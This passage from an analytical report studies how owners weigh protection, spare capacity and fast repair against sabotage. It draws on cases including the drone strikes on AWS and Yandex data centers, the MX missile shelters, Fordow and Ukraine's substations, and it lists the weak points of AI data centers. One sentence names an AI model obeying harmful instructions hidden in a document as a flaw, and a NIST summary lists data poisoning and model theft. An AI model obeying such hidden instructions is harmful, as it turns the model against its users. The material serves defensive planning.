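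Murphy and Stone call companies with weak security and little ability to improve it quickly "trailing-edge organizations". They expect AI to make cyberattacks cheaper, and these attacks would reach such companies even if nobody deflected attacks to them. These companies generally increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack. The costly race in the first example is therefore more likely among leading developers, who watch each other, than among the companies they deflect attacks to.

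A rival that wants to stop one particular developer gains little from attacking another. It will probably look for something its target depends on, such as an electricity supplier, a cooling contractor, a software vendor or a cloud host. As in Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, a supplier with little at stake may spend too little on protection.

Shared hosts have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose five developers use one host, and a breach there would cost each developer 100 and the host 50. A measure that cuts the chance of a breach by 5 percentage points is worth 25 to the developers together, but 5 to each of them and 2.5 to the host. If it costs 10, nobody will buy it alone, although the group should because its combined benefit exceeds the price.

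Many companies can also depend on the same AI model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper, considers many AI agents that run on one model. If the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents while the cost of the attack does not, the model becomes a more attractive target as more companies adopt it. When a breach can spread between companies, they underinvest in prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage that each can pass on to the others.

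Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, whereas Goyal and Vigier's result favors a well-defended hub. Concentrating defense on one host makes sense if the spending makes a breach very unlikely. If a determined attacker would still get in, several separate hosts would be safer, because breaching the hub gives access to every customer at once.

### Remedies for spending too much and too little

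Shared standards work best when breaches spread. In the example where protection costs 18, each owner is willing to protect if the other does, so a rule requiring both to protect leaves both better off. An industry body could enforce such a rule. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could require members to screen their bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. Developers and hosts could likewise refuse network connections to companies that fail an inspection.

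The same rule can be harmful when barriers only move attacks from one owner to another. A standard that requires both owners in the first example to install weak, visible barriers would commit them to a cost of 70 instead of 50. The owners should accept it only if the barriers cut the attacker's chance of success to less than 40 percent or deter attacks altogether.

Insurance can encourage owners to protect against breaches that spread, but it may fail to do so when each owner has a different insurer. An insurer that expects the neighbor to remain unprotected can offer a discount of only 16, which is less than the 18 that protection costs. An insurer that covers both owners can require both to protect and give each a discount of 20. Insurance is less useful against sabotage by states because many policies exclude acts of war.

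One remedy that Varian describes for weakest-link systems is to make owners pay for the damage they pass on. This could also work here, but proving where a breach began can be slow and expensive. Investigators of the Pan Am bombing needed months of forensic work to trace the bag that carried the bomb.

A small fine or subsidy can be enough. In the same example, a fine of slightly more than 2 makes protection the best choice whatever the other owner does, so nobody pays it. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but the government has to pay it. For a shared host, where each owner's benefit is much smaller than the group's, the subsidy has to cover most of the cost, and the customers may be better placed to pay it than the government.

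Subsidies also suit hidden measures that help catch attackers or warn others, such as monitoring that shares details of an attempted intrusion with every developer. Massachusetts requires car insurers to give a discount of at least 25 percent to owners who have both an anti-theft device and a recovery system such as LoJack. The case for subsidizing visible barriers is weaker, because they also raise the risk for other owners.

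Shavell suggests taxing precautions when owners deflect attacks onto each other. Such a tax would be hard to justify for AI developers, given the possible harm to the public. Joint defense is a better remedy, since a group that bears all its members' losses gains nothing by moving an attack from one member to another. The group can also pay for measures that protect everyone, such as intelligence on attackers or air defense for a cluster of sites.

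Business improvement districts show how owners can fund such a group. Property owners in a neighborhood set up a nonprofit that can tax every owner in the district, including those who did not sign the petition for it, so no owner can enjoy the protection without paying. Cook and MacDonald estimate that security spending by these districts in Los Angeles produced social benefits worth about twenty times its cost. A similar group of AI companies could still deflect attacks onto outsiders, so it should admit the small hosts and suppliers its members depend on, even if they cannot pay a full share.

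## Choosing between protection, spare capacity and fast repair

Spending money on protecting a site lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. The owner can instead spend it on spare capacity, which keeps the work going elsewhere, or on faster repair, which shortens the interruption.

### Expected downtime

All three kinds of spending reduce expected downtime, the share of the time that work is interrupted. Let *f* be the number of successful attacks per year of operation and *T* the recovery time in years. On average the site runs for 1/*f* years and then stops for *T*, so its expected downtime is

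*T*/(1/*f* + *T*) = *fT*/(1 + *fT*).

Suppose a rival makes four attacks a year, each with a 25 percent chance of success, and repairs take 90 days. The site runs for an average of 365 days, then stops for 90, so it is down about 20 percent of the time. If better barriers halve the rival's chance of success, the average run doubles to 730 days and downtime falls to 11 percent. Halving the repair time to 45 days has the same effect, because downtime depends only on the product *fT*. Doing both reduces downtime to 6 percent.

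Spare capacity determines how much work continues during repairs. If other sites can make up half of the lost output, the owner in this example loses about 10 percent of its total output instead of 20.

The owner can then compare prices. If guards and fences that halve the rival's chance of success cost $3 million, and spare transformers that halve the repair time cost $1 million, the transformers are the better purchase. They also help after a fire or a drone strike, which a fence would not prevent.

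Some losses, such as destroyed equipment, don't depend on how long an outage lasts, so faster repair doesn't reduce them. Other losses rise more than proportionally with the outage's length. For example, customers may put up with ten one-day outages but leave during a single ten-day outage. In such cases, fast repair is worth more than the formula implies.

Neither halving reduces downtime much if the rival can strike again quickly. A site that takes 90 days to repair and runs for only 15 days between successful attacks is down 86 percent of the time. Halving the repair time lowers that only to 75 percent.

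### How faster repair affects the attacker

A rival who wants to cause delay gains less from an attack if the owner can repair the damage quickly, and so has less reason to pay for one. In the earlier example of a single target under the lottery rule, where V and W were both $10 million, the defender's total cost was $7.5 million.

Suppose V and W are both proportional to the repair time. If the owner halves it, both fall to $5 million, each side spends $1.25 million, and the owner's total cost falls to $3.75 million. The target still survives only half the time, because the two sides' stakes remain equal. If the owner instead makes each dollar of protection twice as effective, the target survives 67 percent of the time, but the total cost falls only to about $5.6 million. The faster repair is therefore worth up to $3.75 million to the owner, and the better protection only about $1.9 million.

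The advantage is smaller if the rival wants something other than delay. For example, a government that strikes a data center to show that it can retaliate may achieve that goal through pictures of the fire alone.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a similar choice for flaws in AI systems, such as an AI assistant's tendency to obey harmful instructions hidden in a document. The defender can pay for discovery, which finds and fixes flaws before anyone exploits them, and for response, which repairs the system after a breach. The attacker sees these investments, then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

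Let *m* be the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and μ (mu) the rate at which it repairs breaches, so that an average repair takes 1/μ. If the attacker finds flaws at rate *x*, it gets there first with probability *x*/(*x* + *m*), which has the same form as the lottery rule. Its gain is proportional to how long the breach lasts, so it gives up once

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*,

where *v* is its gain per unit of time, *r* is how productive its search is, and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort. Because discovery and repair multiply each other, a defender with faster repair needs less discovery to deter the attacker.

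In their numerical example, *m* and μ both start at 1, an extra unit of discovery costs 0.6, and an extra unit of repair costs 1.2. The best plan depends on how much the attacker has to pay:

- When a unit of attack effort costs 0.125, only response receives extra money. The repair rate rises to 2.4, and the defender's total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can improve only discovery.
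- At 0.25, the defender pays for both. The chance of a breach is 58 percent whether or not the defender can speed up repair, but faster repair cuts the expected time in a breached state from 0.58 to 0.25.
- At 0.6, deterrence becomes the best choice. It costs 2.58 if the defender can invest in both and 3.40 if the repair rate is fixed.
- At 4 or more, the existing defenses already deter the attacker.

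In the first case, all the extra money goes to response because deterring such a cheap attack would cost too much. An extra unit of discovery would save the defender only about 0.46, which is less than it costs. An owner who faces frequent, cheap attacks may therefore do best to accept many of them and recover quickly.

Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative and not based on data from real attacks. They also assume that the defender's loss is proportional to the length of the breach, which favors repair. This assumption fits an interrupted service much better than stolen model weights, because a thief can do most of the harm as soon as the copying is finished.

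### Spare sites and coordinated attacks

Suppose an owner needs any three of its sites to do its work and expects each site to survive the year with probability 0.8. If the sites survive or fail independently, an owner with only three sites has a 51 percent chance of keeping all of them. The chance that at least three survive rises to 82 percent with a fourth site, 94 percent with a fifth and 98 percent with a sixth.

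A coordinated attack breaks the assumption that sites fail independently. Suppose the rival attacks all five sites in one year out of five. Each site survives with probability 0.95 in a quiet year and 0.2 in a campaign year, so its average chance is still 0.8. But the chance that at least three survive falls from 94 to 81 percent, because losses now tend to occur in the same year. An analyst who looked at each site's record separately would miss the difference.

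Spare capacity is also expensive. An owner who needs three of five sites keeps 40 percent of its total capacity in reserve. 

The owner can use the reserve for work that can wait. Yandex does something similar, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Its servers answer users' requests by day, and an automatic system switches some of them to model training at night. In an emergency, an owner could stop the training and give the servers to customers, provided the training run saves regular checkpoints. An AI developer that values its research more than its sales could instead take servers from customers to keep the training running.

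### More sites or better protection

Gregory Levitin and the economist Kjell Hausken compared redundancy with protection in a series of papers. In *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (2008), the defender divides a fixed budget between adding identical elements and protecting them. The attacker chooses how many elements to attack and spreads its effort evenly over them, so attacking more elements leaves less effort for each.

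To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the owner has $24 million, each site costs $4 million to build, and any one site can carry all the work. The attacker has $6 million and must destroy every site. The lottery rule decides each fight.

| Sites | Protection per site | Chance that a given site falls | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | $8 million | 27% | 7% |
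| 3 | $4 million | 33% | 3.7% |
| 4 | $2 million | 43% | 3.4% |
| 5 | $0.8 million | 60% | 8% |

Adding a second site helps a lot, a fourth hardly helps, and a fifth makes things worse because it leaves too little money for protection. Against an attacker with $18 million, three sites are best, and all three fall 22 percent of the time.

The last column assumes that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently. If a single flaw could let an attacker into every site at once, the chance of losing them all would equal the chance of losing one, and the owner would do best with one heavily protected site.

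### The strikes on Amazon's sites

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers that can back each other up after a fire or power failure. On March 1, 2026, during Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, objects struck one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. According to 404 Media's *amazon data centers on fire after iranian missile strikes on dubai*, the fire department shut off the building's power and its generators, so the generators could not replace the public grid while firefighters worked.

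Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that standard recovery plans, which rely on one zone to take over from another, failed when two UAE zones were lost at once.

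After the first zone in AWS's Bahrain region went down in March, AWS advised customers to move to other regions. Most did so before the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports this sequence and adds that the UAE is revising its plans for a large AI campus. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same day, customers would have had no time to move.

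On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS said in a statement quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

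Amazon had not rebuilt the sites after six months, but a customer with a copy elsewhere could recover as soon as it moved there. A customer whose only copy was in a destroyed zone could not recover its data at all.

### The strikes on Yandex

In 2020 Yandex prepared for the loss of a data center by switching one off several times a month to check that the others could carry the peak load, according to Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы с сетевой доступностью 5 февраля 2020 года* (2020). The data centers could substitute for one another, but they shared the internal directory that Yandex's computers use to find each other. One of the drills overloaded this directory, and users had trouble reaching Yandex's cloud services for two and a half hours.

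Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that drones struck sites in Sasovo on the night of October 7 to 8, 2026, Kaluga on the morning of October 9, and Vladimir on the night before October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped completely, while the Kaluga site lost part of its equipment.

Yandex had five data centers, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, although a later report from the same outlet counts six. A source familiar with Yandex's systems said the company could cope with losing one, would have serious problems after losing two, and might be unable to run its core services after losing three. If five sites each had a 2 percent chance of failing in any given week, independently of one another, three would fail in the same week only about once in 250 years, but Ukraine caused that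 many failures in a week by choosing its targets.

Spare capacity soon ran short. From October 10, Yandex rationed computing power and storage by hand and gave priority to customers whose critical services were still down, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *Чужие серверы в дата-центре* (2026). The IT expert Diana Raspopova told the outlet's source that a power failure in March 2025 had taken about 12 hours to fix, but that replacing destroyed equipment would take weeks. Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026) reports that Yandex also arranged for three rival cloud companies to take in its customers quickly, and cites an industry source who said replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

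Yandex recovered faster than those delivery times suggest. According to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), it opened a new availability zone in 13 days, which usually takes months, and restored access to its key services by the end of October. Engineers restored payments and money transfers before loans and transaction histories. Taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message, which was cheap spare capacity that needed hardly any computing.

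Yandex could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). It blamed badly damaged equipment and customers' failure to keep backups on its platform, and says that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) reports that Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still switch them off, and that it has not disclosed how many customers lost data.

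Yandex's consumer file-storage service did better because it kept copies of each file at different sites. By the end of November the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files and had not confirmed any case in which every copy was lost. Backups cost far less than a spare data center, so an owner should usually buy them first.

On November 2, President Putin ordered commercial data center operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for services on an official list. If every site keeps a tenth of its capacity free, the reserve can replace one site in ten. An operator with five equal sites would need to keep 60 percent of its capacity free to maintain all its services after losing three. The Russian reserve could be enough for the listed services if they are a small part of the total load.

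Early reports also suggested that the strikes had disabled all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. Yandex later said that the machines were intact and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. The company has an interest in saying so, and no independent inspection has confirmed it. Even if the claim is true, the machines could do no work during the move, and an owner should count that time as downtime too. CNews reports that Yandex gave no date for their return.

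### German industry under bombing, 1943 to 1945

German industry faced a much longer campaign. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, examined the industry's records after Germany's defeat and published a summary report in 1945.

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. After an American raid in August 1943, the plants' output fell to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. A second raid in October did further severe damage but cost the Americans 62 bombers, and they did not return for four months. The Germans used the time to disperse production, run down their stocks and redesign equipment to need fewer bearings. Many machines had survived in the ruined buildings, which made repair easier. By the autumn of 1944, production had returned to its pre-raid level, and the United States Strategic Bombing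 Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later argued that continued attacks would have halted armaments production within about four months. If he was right, the recovery depended on the pause in the attacks as much as on the repairs.

Aircraft production followed a similar course. Heavy raids in February 1944 damaged much of the industry, but the air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, though part of the increase came from a shift toward smaller fighters.

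Synthetic fuel plants were too large and complex to disperse quickly. The plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when regular attacks began in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, despite an enormous repair effort. Repair crews restarted the largest plant, Leuna, several times, but the Allies attacked it 22 times in all, and it averaged 9 percent of its capacity from the first attack until the end of the war.

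A large data center, like Leuna, is hard to disperse once an attack has begun, but workers can move any servers that survive, as they could with the machines at Schweinfurt. Fast repair is therefore most valuable to an owner who can move the work somewhere the rival cannot easily reach, or whose rival needs a long time between attacks.

Dispersal also left aircraft firms dependent on railways to move parts between their many small plants, and Allied attacks on the railways in the last months of the war cut the plants off from each other. An owner who splits one computing job among distant sites would similarly depend on the cables that connect them.

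## Comparing the cost of attack with the cost of defense

At Leuna, each repair gave the Allies a working plant to bomb again. Before paying for any defense, whether walls, spares or repair crews, an owner should ask how much the attacker would have to spend to undo it. The cost-exchange ratio is how much the attacker must spend to undo one more dollar of defense. If a $1 million missile can destroy a $2 million shelter, the ratio is 0.5.

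### The ratio in the contest model

The cost-exchange ratio is closely related to θ, the number of attack dollars that one dollar of defense can match. Under the lottery rule, if the defender adds a dollar, the attacker can restore the old odds by raising its spending in the same proportion, which costs *a*/*d* dollars. When the odds are even, *a* equals θ*d*, so the ratio is θ. When the defender is ahead, the ratio is lower.

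In equilibrium, each side spends in proportion to its stake, so *a*/*d* equals W/V regardless of θ. An owner with ten times as much at stake as the attacker should keep adding protection until the attacker could offset the last dollar of it by spending ten cents. So a ratio below 1 does not prove that the owner has spent too much.

Suppose an asset is worth $100 million to its owner, its loss is worth $10 million to the attacker, and θ is 0.5, so the owner must spend two dollars to match each dollar the attacker spends. In equilibrium, the owner spends $13.9 million, the attacker spends $1.4 million, and the asset survives 83 percent of the time. The owner's spending and expected loss total $30.6 million. With no defense, the owner would lose $100 million to an attacker who spent almost nothing.

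The owner does even better by spending $20 million where the attacker can see it. The attacker could match that defense for $10 million, but that is all it stands to gain, so attacking isn't worthwhile. If the attacker's stake were also $100 million and θ stayed the same, the asset would survive only a third of the time, and the owner's total cost would be $88.9 million.

American officials applied a stricter test to missile defense in the 1980s. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, held that a defense had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it should cost less than the attacker's cheapest way to overcome the addition. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) objects that the value of a defense also depends on its purpose and how much the United States values that purpose. The example supports this objection when the defender has much more at stake. Nitze's test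 makes more sense between two superpowers with similar stakes, because each can keep responding to the other's purchases for decades.

### Hiding missiles among shelters

In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 MX missiles, a new intercontinental type with ten warheads each, among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. It wanted to hide them because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy the silos that housed existing missiles. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a plan in which each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, and a large truck would shuffle the missile and 22 decoys among them. To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, the Soviets would have to attack all 4,600 shelters.

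The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the MX system would cost $37.2 billion to acquire, in 1980 dollars. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of acquiring the system and running it until 2000 at about $70 billion, including expected inflation.

In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, Soule and Davison (1979) calculated for the Congressional Budget Office how many shelters the United States would need for 1,000 of its warheads to survive a Soviet attack. They assumed that the Soviets would have 5,928 warheads. Some of those would go to other targets and some would fail, but the rest would destroy about 3,700 shelters. With 310 missiles spread among 5,500 shelters, about a third of the missiles would survive, enough to carry the 1,000 warheads.

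This kind of protection works well only above a threshold. The first 2,500 shelters would save only about 150 warheads, because the Soviets could hit nearly all of them. Once the shelters outnumbered the attacking warheads, further protection would be fairly cheap. Saving 2,000 warheads would cost $41 billion, only $10 billion more than saving 500. Under the lottery rule, the first dollars do the most good, so an analyst who used it here would greatly overestimate the value of a half-built system.

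Soule and Davison show that the Soviets could also raise the threshold by adding warheads. The costs are in billions of 1980 dollars and include 12.5 years of operation.

| Soviet missiles with multiple warheads | Soviet warheads | Shelters needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550, under a stricter treaty | 3,900 | 3,200 | 27 |
| 820, with no response to the shelters | 5,928 | 5,500 | 35 |
| 820, with a new ten-warhead missile | 8,200 | 7,700 | 41 |
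| 820, with many smaller warheads | 15,000 | 13,800 | 48 |
| 1,400, with many smaller warheads | 23,000 | 21,000 | 63 |

An increase from 5,928 to 23,000 Soviet warheads would raise the American cost by about $28 billion, or $1.6 million per added warhead. The ratio would be above 1 only if each added warhead, with its share of a missile, cost the Soviets more than $1.6 million. According to GAO, the Defense Department assumed that a shelter would cost no more than a Soviet warhead.

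Reagan canceled the shelters on October 2, 1981. He argued that the Soviets could build missiles "more quickly, and just as cheaply" (Reagan Library, 1981). He and the Defense Department made similar assumptions about price, and his case against the shelters rested largely on speed.

The Office of Technology Assessment's figures support his concern about speed. It estimated that the Soviets could aim 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990, which would require 8,250 shelters. At the planned rate of about 100 shelters a month, the United States would not have come close to that number until 1992. A faster program was possible, but the government would have had to choose that program by 1984, before it could know what the Soviets would build.

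A slow program could also have encouraged the Soviets to build more warheads to stay ahead, while a larger and faster one might have persuaded them that building more was pointless. The same pattern appears in the contest model when defenses are visible.

Finding the missiles would have cost the Soviets much less than building thousands of warheads. They could then have attacked all 200 missiles with 400 warheads, two for each occupied shelter. Soule and Davison included more than $900 million for decoys and other ways to conceal the missiles, but warned that new sensors could appear at any time.

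Local opposition may have mattered too. The Office of Technology Assessment expected construction to bring as many as 250,000 people to a thinly populated region and possibly ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland. Reagan said that Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada had not persuaded him to drop the plan.

The government eventually cut the program to 50 missiles in existing silos, which were still vulnerable. Zwart also blames rivalry between the armed services, competition for money and a struggle between Reagan and his opponents in Congress. Because the United States never built the shelters, nobody knows whether the Soviets would have paid to overwhelm them.

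### Burying enrichment at Fordow

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, disclosed it to the IAEA in 2009, and later moved its production of 20 percent enriched uranium there from Natanz. The cost of the plant is not public. To attack such sites, the United States developed a 30,000-pound bomb designed to reach deeply buried targets, which only the B-2 bomber carries in service. Israel has neither the bomb nor the bomber, so the United States was the only enemy of Iran with much hope of successfully attacking the underground halls from the air.

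The United States dropped these bombs on Fordow on June 22, 2025, during Israel's 12-day war with Iran. Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Agencia de Energía Atómica* (2025) reports the first assessment by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. He said that craters were visible but nobody could yet determine the exact effect underground. He expected very significant damage because the explosions were large and centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, are extremely sensitive.

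Electricity mattered as well as depth. According to Avaz's *Agencija za atomsku energiju*, Grossi said that Natanz's underground halls had suffered badly when Israeli attacks cut their power. Fordow avoided this because it had its own emergency supply. A buried plant is still vulnerable if its power supply is exposed.

Inspectors had still not settled the question a year later. In a confidential report described in Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026), the IAEA acknowledged that it had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. In late June, Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Four months later he was still urging Iran to restore access.

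Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council in October that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026. That suggests a long interruption, but inspectors without access could miss underground work. It also reveals little about Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving the uranium would take weeks, if not months, and require special machinery.

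Iran may also have another place to enrich uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that his inspectors had never seen a new underground enrichment site at Isfahan, according to Dawn's *IAEA does not know status of new Iranian enrichment facility in Isfahan*. The site could be an empty hall, or it could already contain centrifuges.

### Shielding Ukraine's substations

Russia began its sustained attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. A report by the research project Green Deal Ukraine counts 5,796 strikes by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. Substations are attractive targets because power stations cannot deliver electricity without them and because their large transformers take a long time to replace.

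Ukraine protected them in layers, starting with sandbags, nets and wire cages full of stones. Sheremet's *Concrete blocks and sandbags* cites a 2023 Financial Times interview in which the prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, claimed that such barriers had worked "80 to 90 percent of the time". The figure comes from the government that built the barriers, and it is a poor guide to direct hits because Shmyhal was referring especially to falling debris and drones that veered off course.

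Concrete shields for transformers came next. B1 TV's *Ucraina își mută stațiile electrice în subteran* puts the cost at about $300 million and reports that shields covered more than half of the state grid operator Ukrenergo's transformers by the end of 2025. UA.News' *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations* reports that Ukrenergo had finished protective work at nearly 120 of 170 sites by October 2026. An international fund had also bought Ukrenergo more than €39 million of transformers and other equipment that year.

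The third layer puts whole substations into underground concrete bunkers. B1 TV reports that by early 2026 Ukrenergo had finished a bunker for one of almost 100 strategic substations and begun a second, at tens of millions of dollars each. Even at $20 million each, 100 bunkers would cost $2 billion, far more than Ukrenergo could afford after the war pushed it into default.

Ukraine has therefore built protection mainly against drones. Its restoration agency said it had completed the main works to protect 110 sites from drones and debris but had signed no contracts in 2025 or 2026 for structures that could withstand missiles, according to Telegraf's *Защиты энергетики от ракет не будет*. Drone protection for Kyiv's critical infrastructure, budgeted at 9.88 billion hryvnias, was 49 percent complete.

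Russia adapted faster than Ukraine could build defenses. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter* describes jet-powered drones, AI-guided munitions, daytime raids, and attacks on the railways that carry coal to power plants. The substations that connect Kyiv to distant power stations could withstand drones but not ballistic missiles. Ukraine's energy ministry counted about 200 hits on the power sector from October 5 to 11.

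Damage to substations can prevent power stations from delivering all the electricity they are able to produce. Hyra's *Volodymyr Zelensky and GUR warn that Russia wants to strike nuclear power* explains that three nuclear plants had to cut their output for three weeks in November 2025 because Russia had damaged large substations and power lines. A year later, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it consumed but still faced serious shortages in Kyiv and several regions, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*.

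These figures don't measure how many attacks the shields defeated, because a count of hits leaves out the damage they prevented. Green Deal Ukraine attributes the grid's survival to protection, fast repair, spare equipment and the work of grid staff. It also criticizes the barriers for their cost, slow construction and poor coordination with air defense.

### What the attacker lacks, and for how long

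Comparing costs in dollars can be misleading when the attacker cannot quickly buy what it lacks. Ukraine's shields probably help mostly by forcing Russia to use a missile where a cheap drone would once have been enough. Even if the missile destroys the shield, Russia can no longer use that missile elsewhere. At Fordow, the bottleneck was a special bomb and a small fleet of aircraft.

The Soviets had no such shortage, because their missiles were powerful enough to carry many more warheads, but a treaty could have created one. Under the stricter limits in Soule and Davison's table, the United States would have saved $8 billion. An owner should therefore find out which resource the attacker would run out of first and choose the protection that uses up the most of it.

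The attacker also needs to know whether an attack has succeeded. Russia can see a city go dark and attack again if the lights come back. At Fordow, an attacker has to guess what happened under the mountain, and may waste bombs on a ruined hall or leave a working one alone. This uncertainty can also hurt the owner, since a cautious attacker may strike again to be sure. An owner who hides the damage should expect more attacks if the attacker has weapons to spare, and gains more from secrecy if the attacker is short of them.

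### Delay and prevention

A defense prevents sabotage if the attacker never succeeds or never tries, and delays it if the attacker needs more time to find a way through. Reagan justified his interim plan to strengthen existing silos as a way to delay the Soviets. He admitted that they could overcome the stronger silos with better missiles, but said that this would take them time and effort.

Fordow operated for more than a decade before the United States bombed it. The mountain protecting it may be part of the reason, but so may diplomacy, since Iran agreed in 2015 to stop enriching uranium there for 15 years. The bombing may only have delayed Iran, which still has trained scientists and perhaps most of its enriched uranium.

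Delaying an attacker can be enough for an owner whose project has an end date. Suppose a rival could defeat a $20 million barrier for $5 million but would need two years to develop the means. The cost-exchange ratio is only 0.25, but the barrier protects the whole project if the owner finishes in 18 months. A grid operator has no end date, so it will have to pay for new defenses each time the attacker adapts.

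## Protecting AI data centers from physical attack

An AI developer may need to protect a data center only until a training run ends, but the site is huge, gives off a lot of heat, and contains equipment that is hard to replace. The first step is to identify the parts whose loss would stop the training.

### Which parts can fail alone

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists five main components of an AI data center: computing equipment, data storage, networks, power and cooling. A site also needs staff to run it and replacement chips to recover from damage.

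A large campus has several halls, so losing one removes only part of its capacity. But a training run that uses all the halls at once can stop when any of them fails. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the failure of a single node (one computer in the cluster) can halt a run that takes weeks. Hardware in such clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, so operators already need software that works around broken machines. The same software would help after a small attack, but not after the loss of most of the site.

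The connection to the power grid is often a single point of failure. The owner can add generators or a second connection, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that some operators are building their own substations. A second connection may be slow to get, since new AI campuses in the United States can wait years for the electricity they need, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

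Spare pumps and chillers are easier to add, but they may all depend on one control system. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people overlook the systems that run cooling, fire suppression and door access. An attacker who took control of these systems could shut down all the computers without attacking them directly.

Outside network links are fairly easy to duplicate if the cables follow separate routes. They also matter less for training than for serving customers, because a training run can continue for a while without them if its data is already on site. The UAE's head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, wants protection to cover substations, cable routes, undersea links and every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026).

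Staff can be a single point of failure if only a few engineers know how to restart the cooling or the cluster. The owner can train others and base some of them away from the site, which costs little compared with a spare data hall.

Chips are probably the hardest part to duplicate. A full spare set would be extremely expensive and soon out of date, so most owners would have to order new chips after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The UAE has a more immediate problem, because it can get advanced US chips without individual licenses only until about April 2027. After that, it might need Washington's approval to replace chips destroyed in an attack.

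The industry grades data centers in four tiers, and Tier 4 is the most resilient. Even in a Tier 4 data center, one strike might destroy both a part and its backup, so the owner still has to check where the backups are.

### What the NIST draft covers

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, appeared in July 2026, and NIST took comments until September 25. It divides a data center's computing environment into four zones (computation, storage, outside access and management) and compares them with the same zones in a scientific supercomputer. The threats it describes include stolen models, poisoned training data and floods of requests that overload a system.

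The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the buildings, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that an attack on power or cooling can also stop the computers, but NIST is addressing those systems separately. The draft therefore doesn't help an owner decide how large an explosion a hall should survive or how many days it should run without grid power.

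A nuclear plant's owner can start from the government's design basis threat, but data center owners have mostly set their own physical security requirements. As of April 2026, the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new requirements specific to data centers, though some former officials and industry insiders thought data center security should move closer to the level of nuclear plants. The federal cybersecurity agency had started studying how a data center failure could spread to hospitals and other services, but a government shutdown halted the work.

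### The redesign of the UAE campus

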